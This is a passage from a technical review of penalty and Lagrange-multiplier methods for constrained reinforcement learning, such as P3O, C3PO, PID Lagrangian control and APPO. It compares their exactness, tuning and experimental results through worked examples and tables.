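A plain hinge with $\kappa = 20$ and a step size of 0.01 makes the two-action policy cycle around an average of $p = 0.31$. CELU with $\alpha = 0.01$ and the same step size settles at 0.37 without cycling, and at 0.35 when $\kappa = 200$. Although CELU is biased, it gets closer to the constrained optimum than the exact hinge penalty, because fixed gradient steps have trouble reaching the hinge's optimum. Too much smoothing cancels this benefit. At $\kappa = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, CELU's optimum is 0.10, which is much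 worse than the hinge's average.

Hazra and colleagues describe a truncated version that would remove even the logarithmic dependence on $\kappa$. It stops the CELU function from falling below $-\alpha(1-h)$ for a small positive number $h$, so the penalty is flat once the cost is more than $\alpha\ln(1/h)$ below the limit. This creates a corner where the slope jumps from zero to $\kappa h$, and the optimum stays at that corner for any $\kappa$ greater than $\lambda^*/h$. The truncated penalty then acts like an exact hinge for a slightly tighter limit, about 1.2 lower when $\alpha = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$. Hazra and colleagues left the truncation out because their experiments didn't need it.

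### A softplus without a coefficient

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO* (2024), smooth the hinge on both sides of the limit. The name stands for Permeable Penalty Barrier-based Policy Optimization, and "permeable" means that some of the penalty extends into the feasible region. The penalty is the softplus function

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its slope rises from near 0 far below the limit to near 1 far above it, and equals 1/2 at the limit.

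If the penalty had a coefficient $\kappa$, the optimum would be at $x = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(\kappa/\lambda^* - 1)$, which is at the limit only when $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$. In the two-action example with $\beta = 10$, coefficients of 1.5, 2 and 20 give $p = 0.47$, 0.40 and 0.11, respectively.

P2BPO's printed loss has no coefficient. Dey and colleagues first define a hinge multiplied by a parameter that rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. When they replace the hinge with softplus, this parameter disappears from the formula, although their pseudocode still updates it. Without the parameter, the penalty's slope never reaches 1, so the penalty can't enforce any limit whose Lagrange multiplier is 1 or more. Milosevic and colleagues suspect that this explains P2BPO's costs in their tests, which were so high that they left the method out of a summary plot. Dey and colleagues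 report much lower costs, perhaps because their code uses the parameter.

Their theorem doesn't rule out large violations. It states that the optimal values of the penalized and constrained problems differ by at most $m\ln 2/\beta$ with $m$ constraints, but the proof shows only that the penalized optimum is at most that much higher than the constrained one. Suppose the risky action earns 2 and $\beta = 10$. The constrained optimum has a loss of −0.8, while always taking the risky action has a penalized loss of $-2 + 0.6 = -1.4$, which is 0.6 lower. This satisfies the proven bound, which only limits how far the best penalized loss can be above −0.8 (at most 0.07), even though the policy incurs two and a half times the permitted cost.

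The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of $x$. Dey and colleagues multiply the excess by $1-\gamma$, as P3O does. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 10$, the penalty's slope is 0.38 when the discounted cost is 5 below the limit and 0.62 when it is 5 above, so the penalty acts much like a fixed reward weight of about 1/2.

Dey and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 1, 10, 15 and 100 on a task in which a humanoid robot runs. At $\beta = 1$, the cost oscillated and the reward was low. At $\beta = 100$, the cost fluctuated near the limit, as they expected from a near-ReLU penalty. A value of 10 gave the best balance, and small changes around it made little difference. The task is a weak test of behavior at the limit, because every algorithm had zero cost on it in their final evaluation.

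### A barrier with a bounded slope

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, return to the logarithmic barrier but make it defined everywhere. They abbreviate the method to PCPO, which is also the name of an unrelated projection method from 2020. For one constraint, the penalty is

$$\varphi_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\ln(-x) & x \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2},\\[4pt] \tau x + \frac{1}{\tau}\left(1 + 2\ln\tau\right) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

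The barrier's slope grows as the cost approaches the limit and reaches $\tau$ at a distance of $1/\tau^2$. From there the penalty continues past the limit as a straight line with the same slope, so unlike IPO's barrier, it also works for infeasible policies.

If $\tau$ is larger than $\lambda^*$, the optimum is $1/(\tau\lambda^*)$ below the limit. In the two-action example, $\tau = 10$ gives $p = 0.3$ and $\tau = 100$ gives $p = 0.39$. Raising $\tau$ therefore brings the optimum closer to the limit while strengthening the penalty above it, whereas raising $\kappa$ in IP3O moves the optimum farther from the limit. The reward lost in this example is exactly $1/\tau$, which matches the main term in Yang and colleagues' bound, $m/\tau$. But the steeper penalty from a large $\tau$ can cause the same large corrective steps as a large $\kappa$.

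The bound also has a term for an "intrinsic reward", a bonus that the algorithm adds when the policy is near the limit. Yang and colleagues say that the bonus encourages actions that stay in the feasible region. But it grows with the absolute value of an action's cost advantage, so it doesn't distinguish actions that raise the cost from actions that lower it. In the two-action example at $p = 0.35$, the risky action has a cost advantage of 0.65 and the safe action −0.35, so the risky action gets the larger bonus.

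Yang and colleagues tested four values of $\tau$ on robots with speed limits. Performance changed little overall, though it was more sensitive to $\tau$ on harder tasks. Larger values gave higher reward and higher cost, as the formula for the optimum predicts. In their main results for these tasks, the average cost was about 4% to 6% below each limit. Their algorithm uses a second-order trust-region update instead of PPO's clipping, so the results don't show how the penalty would behave in P3O's loss.

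*CSPO* (2026) and Ding et al. (2026) use a squared hinge, which has zero slope at the limit, and meet the slope condition by adding a multiplier that supplies the missing slope of $\lambda^*$. This multiplier has to be learned during training.

### Is a linear penalty too weak for large violations?

Gao and colleagues designed Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO) to reduce large violations faster than P3O's linear penalty does. It mixes a linear and a quadratic term. With $x_+ = \max(0, x)$ and $\kappa$ for their factor $1/\mu$, the penalty is

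$$\kappa\left[a\,x_+ + (1-a)\,x_+^2\right].$$

In Gao and colleagues' method, the penalty comes from what they call a Penalty Metric Network. Two neural networks learn to predict the linear and quadratic costs, but the weight $a$ follows a hand-written rule. The weight is 1 when the normalized excess is at most 1/2, 0.5 when the excess is between 1/2 and 1, and 0 above that.

In a convex problem, P3O's hinge is exact however far over the limit the policy starts, so EPO's quadratic term can help only by making training faster, which it does for plain gradient steps. Suppose reward rises by 1 per unit of cost, training adjusts the cost directly with a step size of 0.01, and the policy starts 10 over the limit. A hinge with $\kappa = 2$ lowers the cost by 0.01 per step and needs 1,000 steps. EPO's penalty with the same coefficient needs about 150. A hinge with $\kappa = 20$ needs about 53, but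 it still takes steps of 0.19 just above the limit. EPO's advantage is therefore that its penalty can be steep far from the limit and mild close to it.

PPO's limits on update size reduce this advantage. If the reward and cost gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step of fixed length moves 89% as far down the cost gradient at $\kappa = 2$ as it would if it ignored the reward, and 99.9% as far at $\kappa = 20$, so a steeper penalty can add little. At P3O's usual coefficient with normalized advantages, slow progress is probably due more to the KL limit and clipping than to the linear penalty.

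A difference in clipping could also explain part of EPO's faster progress. EPO's cost term, as printed, takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, whereas P3O's takes the larger. Outside the clip range, EPO's term therefore keeps rewarding reductions in cost but stops penalizing further increases.

In a non-convex problem, a faster-growing penalty can also move the optimum. In the earlier problem of maximizing $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 3, subject to $x \le 1$, the multiplier is 2, but the plain hinge needs $\kappa$ above 4 to make $x = 1$ the global optimum and at least 6 to remove the false optimum at $x = 3$. Exceeding the limit by $e = x - 1$ adds $2e + e^2$ to the reward, so a penalty of $\kappa(e + e^2)$ outweighs the gain everywhere for any $\kappa$ above 2 and also removes the false optimum. Adding a quadratic term to the hinge while keeping the linear one preserves exactness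 and can lower the coefficient that a non-convex problem needs.

EPO's rule does keep the linear term close to the limit. With $a = 1$ the penalty is P3O's hinge, and Gao and colleagues prove that it is exact when $\kappa$ exceeds the largest multiplier. But their implementation replaces $x_+$ with the smooth function $\ln(1 + e^x)$ and multiplies the penalty by $e^x$, which it treats as a constant when computing gradients. Near the limit, training then settles where

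$$\kappa\, e^x\, \frac{e^x}{1 + e^x} = \lambda^*.$$

The solution is $x = 0$ only if $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$. In units of normalized cost, it is −1.4 at $\kappa = 20\lambda^*$ and −2.3 at $\kappa = 100\lambda^*$. Gao and colleagues' algorithm keeps raising $\kappa$ during training, which moves the solution farther below the limit. They claim that the implemented version converges to the feasible region, which is weaker than converging to the constrained optimum.

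The ablations use one navigation task. The mixed penalty did better than a purely linear or purely quadratic one, and the smooth version trained more stably than the ReLU version. Both results are plausible given the calculations above, but neither experiment varied $\kappa$.

### Moving the hinge

C3PO leaves the hinge's shape alone and changes its position. Let $b = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ be the remaining cost budget at the start of an update, and let $\Delta_C$ be the predicted change in cost. The penalty is

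$$\kappa \max\left(0,\; \Delta_C - \min(b,\, wb)\right), \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

If the policy is below the limit, the penalty starts once the update has used a fraction $w$ of the remaining budget. If it is above the limit, $b$ is negative and the minimum is $b$, so the penalty is the same as P3O's. Setting $w = 1$ gives P3O in both cases.

Milosevic and colleagues use $w = 0.05$. In the two-action example, the budget at $p = 0.2$ is 0.2, so the first update can raise $p$ only to 0.21. The hinge moves closer to the limit as the policy does. Each update leaves 95% of the remaining budget, so the budget halves about every 14 updates. After 45 updates, a tenth of the original budget remains and $p$ is 0.38.

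C3PO is designed to follow the central path, the series of optima that a barrier method passes through as its weight shrinks to zero. A logarithmic barrier of weight $t$ puts the optimum of the two-action example at $0.4 - t$. C3PO's updates produce the same points, with $t$ shrinking by 5% with each update. Because the remaining budget keeps shrinking, C3PO avoids the bias of a barrier with a fixed weight.

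The fraction $w$ comes from an earlier trust-region method by the same researchers, C-TRPO. That method limits a barrier term, which for an update that uses a fraction $u$ of the budget equals

$$-u - \ln(1-u).$$

The barrier term depends only on $u$ and increases with it, so capping the term is the same as capping the fraction of the budget. A cap of 0.05 on the fraction corresponds to a cap of about 0.0013 on the barrier term. C3PO replaces the barrier term with a hinge at that fraction. The hinge is also defined for infeasible policies.

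The penalty stays exact if $\kappa$ exceeds each update's multiplier. In a convex problem, training can't stall at a suboptimal policy that is below the limit, because some of the budget is always available for a small improvement. But the required coefficient doesn't fall. In the two-action example, each update still needs $\kappa$ above 1.

C3PO reduces the effect of some errors in the cost estimate. If the estimate is 3 too low, a P3O update can end 3 above the limit, while a C3PO update from below the limit ends only 0.15 above its intended cost, because the error is multiplied by $w$. But when an overestimate makes a feasible policy look infeasible, C3PO corrects for the whole apparent excess, and later updates recover only 5% of the budget at a time. If estimates have Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and every update stops exactly at its hinge, a rough calculation puts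 the average cost about $1.2\sigma$ below the limit. This margin doesn't depend on $\kappa$, provided $\kappa$ is large enough. The margin could partly explain why C3PO's final costs were lower than P3O's on all four of Milosevic and colleagues' running tasks.

Milosevic and colleagues don't report tests of different values of $w$ or $\kappa$. Their comparison with P3O is the closest to an ablation, since P3O is C3PO with $w = 1$, but the two also used different coefficients (30 and 20), and C3PO's follows a linear schedule. The paper doesn't give the schedule's starting and final values. If $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 30, it would pass a threshold of 1 after about 3% of the run. Until then the penalty would be too weak to hold the policy to its 5% allowance, so a slow schedule works against the aim of staying on the central path.

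### The penalties side by side

In the table, $x$ is the predicted excess cost, $x_+$ is its positive part and $b$ is the remaining budget. The exactness column assumes a convex problem with a binding limit.

| Method | Penalty | Exact at a finite coefficient? | Parameters besides $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | $\kappa x_+$ | yes, for $\kappa > \lambda^*$ | none |
| C3PO | $\kappa \max(0,\, x + (1-w)b)$ below the limit, $\kappa x_+$ above | yes, as the remaining budget shrinks to zero | $w$, schedule for $\kappa$ |
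| IP3O | $\kappa\,\text{CELU}(x)$ | no, optimum $\alpha\ln(\kappa/\lambda^*)$ below the limit | $\alpha$ |
| P2BPO | $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$ | no, and too weak if $\lambda^* \ge 1$ | $\beta$ (no $\kappa$ in the printed loss) |
| EPO, in theory | $\kappa[a x_+ + (1-a)x_+^2]$ | yes, with $a = 1$ near the limit and $\kappa > \lambda^*$ | rule for $a$, schedule for $\kappa$ |
| EPO, as implemented | the same with $\ln(1 + e^x)$ for $x_+$, multiplied by $e^x$ | only at $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$ | the same |
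| Yang and colleagues | logarithmic barrier with a linear extension | no, optimum $1/(\tau\lambda^*)$ below the limit | $\tau$ in place of $\kappa$, settings for the intrinsic reward |

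## How does a fixed penalty differ from an adaptive multiplier?

P3O's penalty can also be written as a Lagrangian whose multiplier changes with the cost. For an excess cost $g = J_C - d$,

$$\kappa \max(0,\, g) = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le \kappa} \lambda g.$$

The hinge acts like a multiplier that equals $\kappa$ when the predicted cost is above the limit and 0 when it is below. It depends only on the current prediction, not on earlier costs.

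PPO-Lagrangian, the standard adaptive method, changes its multiplier gradually. After each batch of data it sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)\right),$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier's learning rate, and then runs a PPO update at that fixed price. With $\eta_\lambda = 0$ the multiplier never changes, which gives the fixed reward weight.

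### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

In the two-action example, suppose that each update changes $p$ by $0.1(1-\lambda)$ and that $\eta_\lambda = 1$. Training starts at $p = 0.6$ with a multiplier of zero.

| Update | Multiplier | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 23 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The policy is over the limit from the start, but the first three updates raise $p$ because the multiplier is still below $\lambda^* = 1$. The multiplier then keeps growing while the cost exceeds the limit. By the time $p$ is back at 0.4, the multiplier is 2.1, so $p$ continues down to 0.05. After that, $p$ keeps swinging between about 0.08 and 0.72, and each cycle takes about 20 updates. With the same policy steps, a hinge penalty with $\kappa = 2$ brings $p$ to 0.4 in two updates, after which $p$ alternates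 between 0.4 and 0.5.

Over a full cycle, $p$ averages close to 0.4, because the multiplier can return to its earlier value only if overshoots and undershoots of the limit roughly cancel. The average policy is then about right, but the final policy depends on when training stops.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings using control theory. The usual multiplier update is an integral controller, which responds to the sum of all past errors. Such controllers tend to lag a quarter of a cycle behind the error, as in the table, where the multiplier peaks just as $p$ passes 0.4. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the tasks they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The policy can oscillate even when the multiplier starts at the correct value, as in the example, where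 starting from $p = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1$ makes $p$ swing between 0.2 and 0.6.

Convergence proofs usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and Ding and colleagues assume that the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's shrinks to zero. In practice, however, a slow multiplier can leave the policy over the constraint limit for many updates before the multiplier is large enough to bring it back.

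A multiplier that adapts too quickly can lower the return. When Stooke and colleagues raised the learning rate on a task with a four-legged robot, the cost oscillations became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, but the return also fell. On a similar task, a learning rate of 0.1 made the multiplier jump between extremes from one update to the next, and they attribute the lower return to these jumps. If it is capped, a multiplier that jumps like this is almost a hinge penalty, and too large a $\kappa$ loses reward in the two-action example in much the same way.

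### How PID control damps the swings

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, which turns it into a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\, g + K_I \sum g + K_D\, (\text{rise in cost})\right).$$

The integral term is the old multiplier, with $K_I$ as its learning rate. The proportional term responds to the current excess. The derivative term responds to an increase in cost since the previous update, even when the cost is below the limit.

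Their argument for the proportional term treats training as continuous motion. Suppose the parameters $x$ follow the gradient of a loss $f$ plus $\lambda$ times an equality constraint $g(x) = 0$. With integral control alone,

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + K_I\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls $x$ towards the limit, and $A$ acts as friction. In the two-action example, reward and cost are both linear in $p$, so $A$ is zero and the oscillation has no damping. A proportional term replaces $A$ with $A + K_P \nabla g \nabla g^\top$, which adds friction in the direction that changes the cost.

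With $K_P = 5$ and the rest of the example unchanged, the multiplier is already 1.2 in the first update, so $p$ starts falling at once. It reaches 0.47 after five updates and 0.41 after ten, then settles at 0.4 with almost no overshoot. Each update multiplies the size of the swing by $\sqrt{1 - 0.1K_P}$, which is 1 without the proportional term and about 0.71 with it. Curvature in the problem also damps the swing. If the reward were $2p - p^2$, the swing would shrink by about 11% per update even with $K_P = 0$. Setting $K_P$ too high causes a new instability. At $K_P = 20$, $p$ overshoots the limit by more on each update.

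In experiments, proportional control made the method much less sensitive to the learning rate. On the four-legged robot task, it removed most of the oscillation at learning rates above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high at rates up to about 0.1. On another task, the derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

PID gains depend on the units of reward and cost, just as $\kappa$ does. Stooke and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, which encourages a multiplier near 1. With this rescaling, multiplying the rewards by 0.1 or 10 barely changed training. They also divide the whole policy gradient by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the policy steps larger, whereas P3O's loss has no such division.

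*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) studies the version without a derivative term. Each update adds $K_I$ times the violation and $K_P$ times its recent change to the multiplier. If the violation is shrinking fast enough, the multiplier starts to fall while the constraint is still violated, which prevents much of the overshoot. Ordinary positive momentum is equivalent to a negative $K_P$. It raises the multiplier more when the violation is shrinking, which makes the swings worse.

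Their experiments are outside reinforcement learning. In one, they trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of the parameters in each layer. With the ordinary multiplier update, layers ended 5 to 28 percentage points below that limit, which wasted capacity. With proportional-integral (PI) control, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%.

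The same experiment included "dual restarts", which reset the multiplier to zero once the constraint holds with some slack. The reset matches the hinge's downward jump, but the multiplier still rises gradually. Dual restarts removed the overshoot and left violations of up to 1.2 points, with a test accuracy of 85.3%. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that a noisy estimate can trigger the reset by mistake. The hinge has the same weakness near the limit.

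Noise is also a problem for PI control, because the proportional term passes it directly into the multiplier. On a fairness task, PI control was unstable without smoothing, and averaging the violation over many measurements fixed the instability. Cost estimates in reinforcement learning are always noisy, and Stooke and colleagues also smooth theirs.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary adaptive multiplier, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both as special cases of a more general controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances acting on the cost.

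### Adding a quadratic penalty to the multiplier

An augmented Lagrangian combines a learned multiplier with a quadratic penalty. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that PI control is equivalent to this method when the model takes one gradient step per multiplier update.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to PPO and call the result APPO. Before clipping, and with one constraint, APPO maximizes

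$$J_R - \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\max\left(0,\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma} + g\right)^2 - \frac{\lambda^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

The slope of this penalty is the weight it puts on cost, $\max(0, \lambda + \sigma g)$, where $\lambda$ is a learned multiplier and $\sigma g$ is a proportional term with gain $\sigma$. The equivalence with PI control is only approximate because PPO takes many gradient steps per update. A PI controller sets the weight from the cost measured at the start of an update, whereas APPO's weight changes with the predicted cost during the update, as P3O's does.

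The learned multiplier corrects the quadratic penalty's overshoot. Dai and colleagues show that the violation near the optimum is about

$$\frac{\lambda^* - \lambda}{\sigma}.$$

In the two-action example with $\sigma = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, the best policy is $p = 0.5$. APPO then adds $\sigma g = 1$ to the multiplier, which brings it to the correct value, so the next optimum is $p = 0.4$. This assumes that each update fully optimizes the policy, which PPO doesn't do. In the published update rule, $\sigma$ also sets the size of the multiplier's step, but Dai and colleagues list the multiplier's learning rate as a separate setting. The penalty also starts before a violation, at $\lambda/\sigma$ below the limit, which is $p = 0.3$ once $\lambda = 1$.

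Dai and colleagues prove that the augmented and original problems have the same solutions for every $\sigma$ above some finite threshold. The augmentation can help in the earlier problem of maximizing $x^2$ between 0 and 3 subject to $x \le 1$, where the hinge removed the false optimum at $x = 3$ only if $\kappa$ was at least 6. With $\lambda$ at its correct value of 2, any $\sigma$ above 2 removes it.

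But the multiplier must first converge. If it starts at $\lambda = 0$ with $\sigma = 3$ and each round is fully optimized, $x$ cycles through 3, 0, 0 indefinitely. With $\sigma = 10$, the first two values of $x$ are 1.25 and 0.94, and the sequence converges to 1.

APPO increases $\sigma$ whenever a measure of the violation exceeds $1/\sigma$. This rule uses the measured cost, unlike the growth schedule in P3O's pseudocode. However, the threshold shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, while sampling noise does not, so $\sigma$ could keep growing after the policy has settled. The published pseudocode does not cap $\sigma$.

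### PPO-EAL and its coefficient sweep

Ding and colleagues use a simpler objective in PPO-EAL:

$$J_R - \lambda g - \frac{\beta}{2}\max(0,\, g)^2.$$

The quadratic part now acts only above the limit. They claim in their exactness theorem that for a large enough finite $\beta$ and a multiplier close enough to $\lambda^*$, any feasible stationary point satisfies the KKT conditions of the original problem. This is false in the two-action example. At $\lambda = 1$ the objective is flat for every $p$ below 0.4, so $p = 0.2$ is feasible and stationary, even though a slightly higher $p$ would earn more reward and stay within the limit. Their proof treats the objective as a standard augmented Lagrangian like APPO's, but the two objectives differ below the limit. When $\lambda = 1$, APPO's objective has its only peak at $p = 0.4$.

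A separate convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the points where training can settle satisfy complementary slackness. The policy $p = 0.2$ with $\lambda = 1$ violates that condition, and in training the multiplier would fall until $p$ rose again.

PPO-EAL's optional "momentum" adds a multiple of the latest change in cost to each multiplier update. Over successive updates, these changes sum to a term proportional to the current cost, so the "momentum" is the proportional part of a PI controller. Its effect is the opposite of the positive momentum that Sohrabi and colleagues warn against.

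To test the quadratic coefficient $\beta$, Ding and colleagues trained a four-legged robot under limits on joint position, velocity and torque. They set $\beta$ to between 1 and 100 times the multiplier's learning rate. The table gives average violation rates over the last 100 training iterations, as multiples of the allowed rate, and the last column gives their own assessment.

| $\beta$ / learning rate | Position | Velocity | Torque | Limits met? |
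|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 | yes |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.36 | yes |
| 20 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.72 | yes |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.60 | no |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.82 | no |

They conclude that coefficients up to 20 are safe, and suggest that larger ones let the penalty dominate the gradient and amplify noise. The evidence for a cutoff is weak. The runs at 10 and 20 pass because their final values were just inside the limits, although their averages exceeded them. The difference between random seeds is also larger than any trend in the table. Four other seeds run with the smallest coefficient had average torque violations of 1.4 to 2.6 times the allowed rate. The reward hardly changed across the sweep, from 27.36 to 27.58.

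The sweep also provides little evidence about the exactness theorem. The theorem requires a sufficiently large coefficient, but the default $\beta$ equals the multiplier's learning rate, and Ding and colleagues describe it as a mild regularizer. As printed, the squared term in the training loss leaves out the current excess, $J_C(\pi_k) - d$. It would then penalize any predicted increase in cost, even when the cost is far below the limit, and would have no effect at the start of an update when the cost is already above the limit.

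### Scaling the correction by the cost gradient

*CSPO* starts from the shortest step back to the limit. If the cost is locally linear in the network's weights, the smallest change that removes an excess $g$ is

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

The algorithm aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess, because the gradient is noisy. It adds the penalty

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)^2}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

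to an ordinary Lagrangian loss, with the gradient norm computed once at the start of each update. At that point, the penalty's gradient equals $\alpha$ times the shortest step.

A plain gradient step on the hinge lowers the cost more where the constraint is steep, whereas the *CSPO* correction for a given excess lowers it by the same amount regardless of steepness. The correction also stays the same if every cost and the limit are multiplied by ten, since $g\,\nabla g$ and $\|\nabla g\|^2$ both grow a hundredfold. It still depends on the scale of the rewards, because the reward gradient is not normalized.

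By this calculation, recovery should take equally long on flat and steep parts of the constraint. In the paper's measurements, recovery took longer on steep parts, for example 5.3 training epochs versus 3.6 on Ant and 6.2 versus 2.3 on Humanoid. *CSPO* interprets the slower recovery as deliberate caution that preserves reward. The calculation leaves out the reward gradient and the learned multiplier, which also affect recovery.

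The correction can't enforce the limit without the multiplier. In the two-action example, it adds at most 0.6 to the weight on cost, since $\alpha$ is at most 1 and the excess is at most 0.6. With $\lambda = 0$, the weight would stay below 1 and $p$ would rise to 1. The paper's guarantee has the same limitation, since the correction is certain to reduce the violation only when the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$.

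The user must also choose the fraction $\alpha$. The main experiments use 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. The paper suggests another option, which is to set $\alpha$ to the cost's excess over the limit divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1. A cost of 30 with a limit of 25 would give 0.2.

The methods differ mainly in the price they charge per unit of cost:

| Method | Price at excess $g$ | Settings to choose |
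|---|---|---|
| P3O | $\kappa$ if $g > 0$, otherwise 0 | $\kappa$ |
| PPO-Lagrangian | $\lambda$ | starting multiplier, learning rate |
| PID control | $\max(0, K_P g + K_I \sum g + K_D \cdot \text{rise})$ | three gains |
| APPO | $\max(0, \lambda + \sigma g)$ | starting multiplier, learning rate, starting $\sigma$ and its growth rate |
| PPO-EAL | $\lambda + \beta\max(0, g)$ | starting multiplier, learning rate, $\beta$, optional momentum gain |
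| *CSPO* | $\lambda + \alpha\max(0, g)/\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$ | starting multiplier, learning rate, $\alpha$ |

### Which is easier to tune?

Zhang and colleagues argue that adaptive multipliers are hard to use because results depend on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, and poor choices can be catastrophic for both reward and cost. P3O adds only one setting to PPO, and they report that this setting is easy to tune.

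A badly chosen learning rate can spoil a whole run. If $\lambda^*$ is 12, roughly the earlier estimate for Ant in raw units, and the cost stays 10 above the limit, a learning rate of 0.001 takes 1,200 updates to raise the multiplier from zero to $\lambda^*$, but P3O's runs on the Circle task had only about 333 updates.

Dai and colleagues reply that P3O's coefficient is also hard to tune, because it must exceed an unknown multiplier and larger values increase the estimation error. They tuned several methods on PointGoal with a cost limit of 50, then ran them with the same settings at a limit of 25. APPO adapted to the new limit, while P3O and IPO appeared to need retuning. Since $\lambda^*$ usually rises as the limit tightens, a coefficient tuned at 50 may be too small at 25. Zhang and colleagues tested several limits on AntCircle and found no such problem.

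The same paper has a related result for FOCOPS, which caps its adaptive multiplier. The cap stopped the oscillation but made the constraint harder to satisfy. A cap below $\lambda^*$ would have this effect, for the same reason that a hinge with too small a $\kappa$ does.

Ramirez and colleagues make a broader case against fixed penalties in deep learning, but they explicitly exempt classical penalties on violations, which include P3O's hinge. The exemption matters in their example of minimizing $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a set level. No fixed weight on $\sin x$ can solve this problem, but if the level is 0.6, a hinge with any $\kappa$ above 2 makes the correct solution the global optimum, although a false local optimum remains at $x = \pi/2$. An adaptive multiplier also finds the correct solution in their tests, but only with PI control and enough damping.

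They also argue that a multiplier's learning rate is easier to tune than a penalty coefficient, because changing it affects how well training solves the problem but doesn't change the problem itself. In their test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The adaptive multiplier met this target closely for learning rates spanning several orders of magnitude, while no fixed coefficient on the same grid did. Those coefficients multiplied the constraint function itself, so the test doesn't show how well a hinge penalty would have worked. In a convex problem, changing a hinge coefficient within the range above $\lambda^*$ affects only how well training finds the solution, not the solution itself. Below $\lambda^*$, changing the coefficient changes the solution, as it does with a fixed weight on the constraint function.

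Their third argument, about accountability, is that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision. P3O states its limit in the loss, so anyone can compare the final cost with that limit. But lowering $\kappa$ below $\lambda^*$ would still relax the requirement without changing the stated limit.

Some adaptive methods also need an upper bound on the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a cap for each environment by testing eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The cap is the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty, which gave caps from 1 to 30. This rule depends only on reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the cap exceeds $\lambda^*$. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked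 at 25% to 46% of the cap, so a fixed hinge coefficient set to the cap would have been about two to four times that peak.

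## What do head-to-head experiments show?

In the first published comparison in 2022, P3O earned about a third more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on both tasks tested. Later results are less favorable. P3O usually stays within the cost limit, but it barely learns on some tasks. In a 2026 comparison on four simulated robots, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than P3O on three. None of these studies reports tuning $\kappa$ for each task, so they mainly show how well P3O works with a default setting.

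A policy can earn a high reward by exceeding the cost limit, so rewards mean little without the costs. On Ant, with a cost limit of 25, Milosevic and colleagues found that unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 5,402 at a cost of 887, while every constrained method earned between 3,000 and 3,300.

### The 2022 comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five random seeds. P3O used $\kappa = 20$ on both tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 1 and had a learning rate of 0.05. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

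| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |

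P3O's reward was 34% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on AntCircle and 31% higher on PointGather. The paper's text gives 24% and 23%, apparently because it divides the difference by P3O's reward instead of PPO-Lagrangian's.

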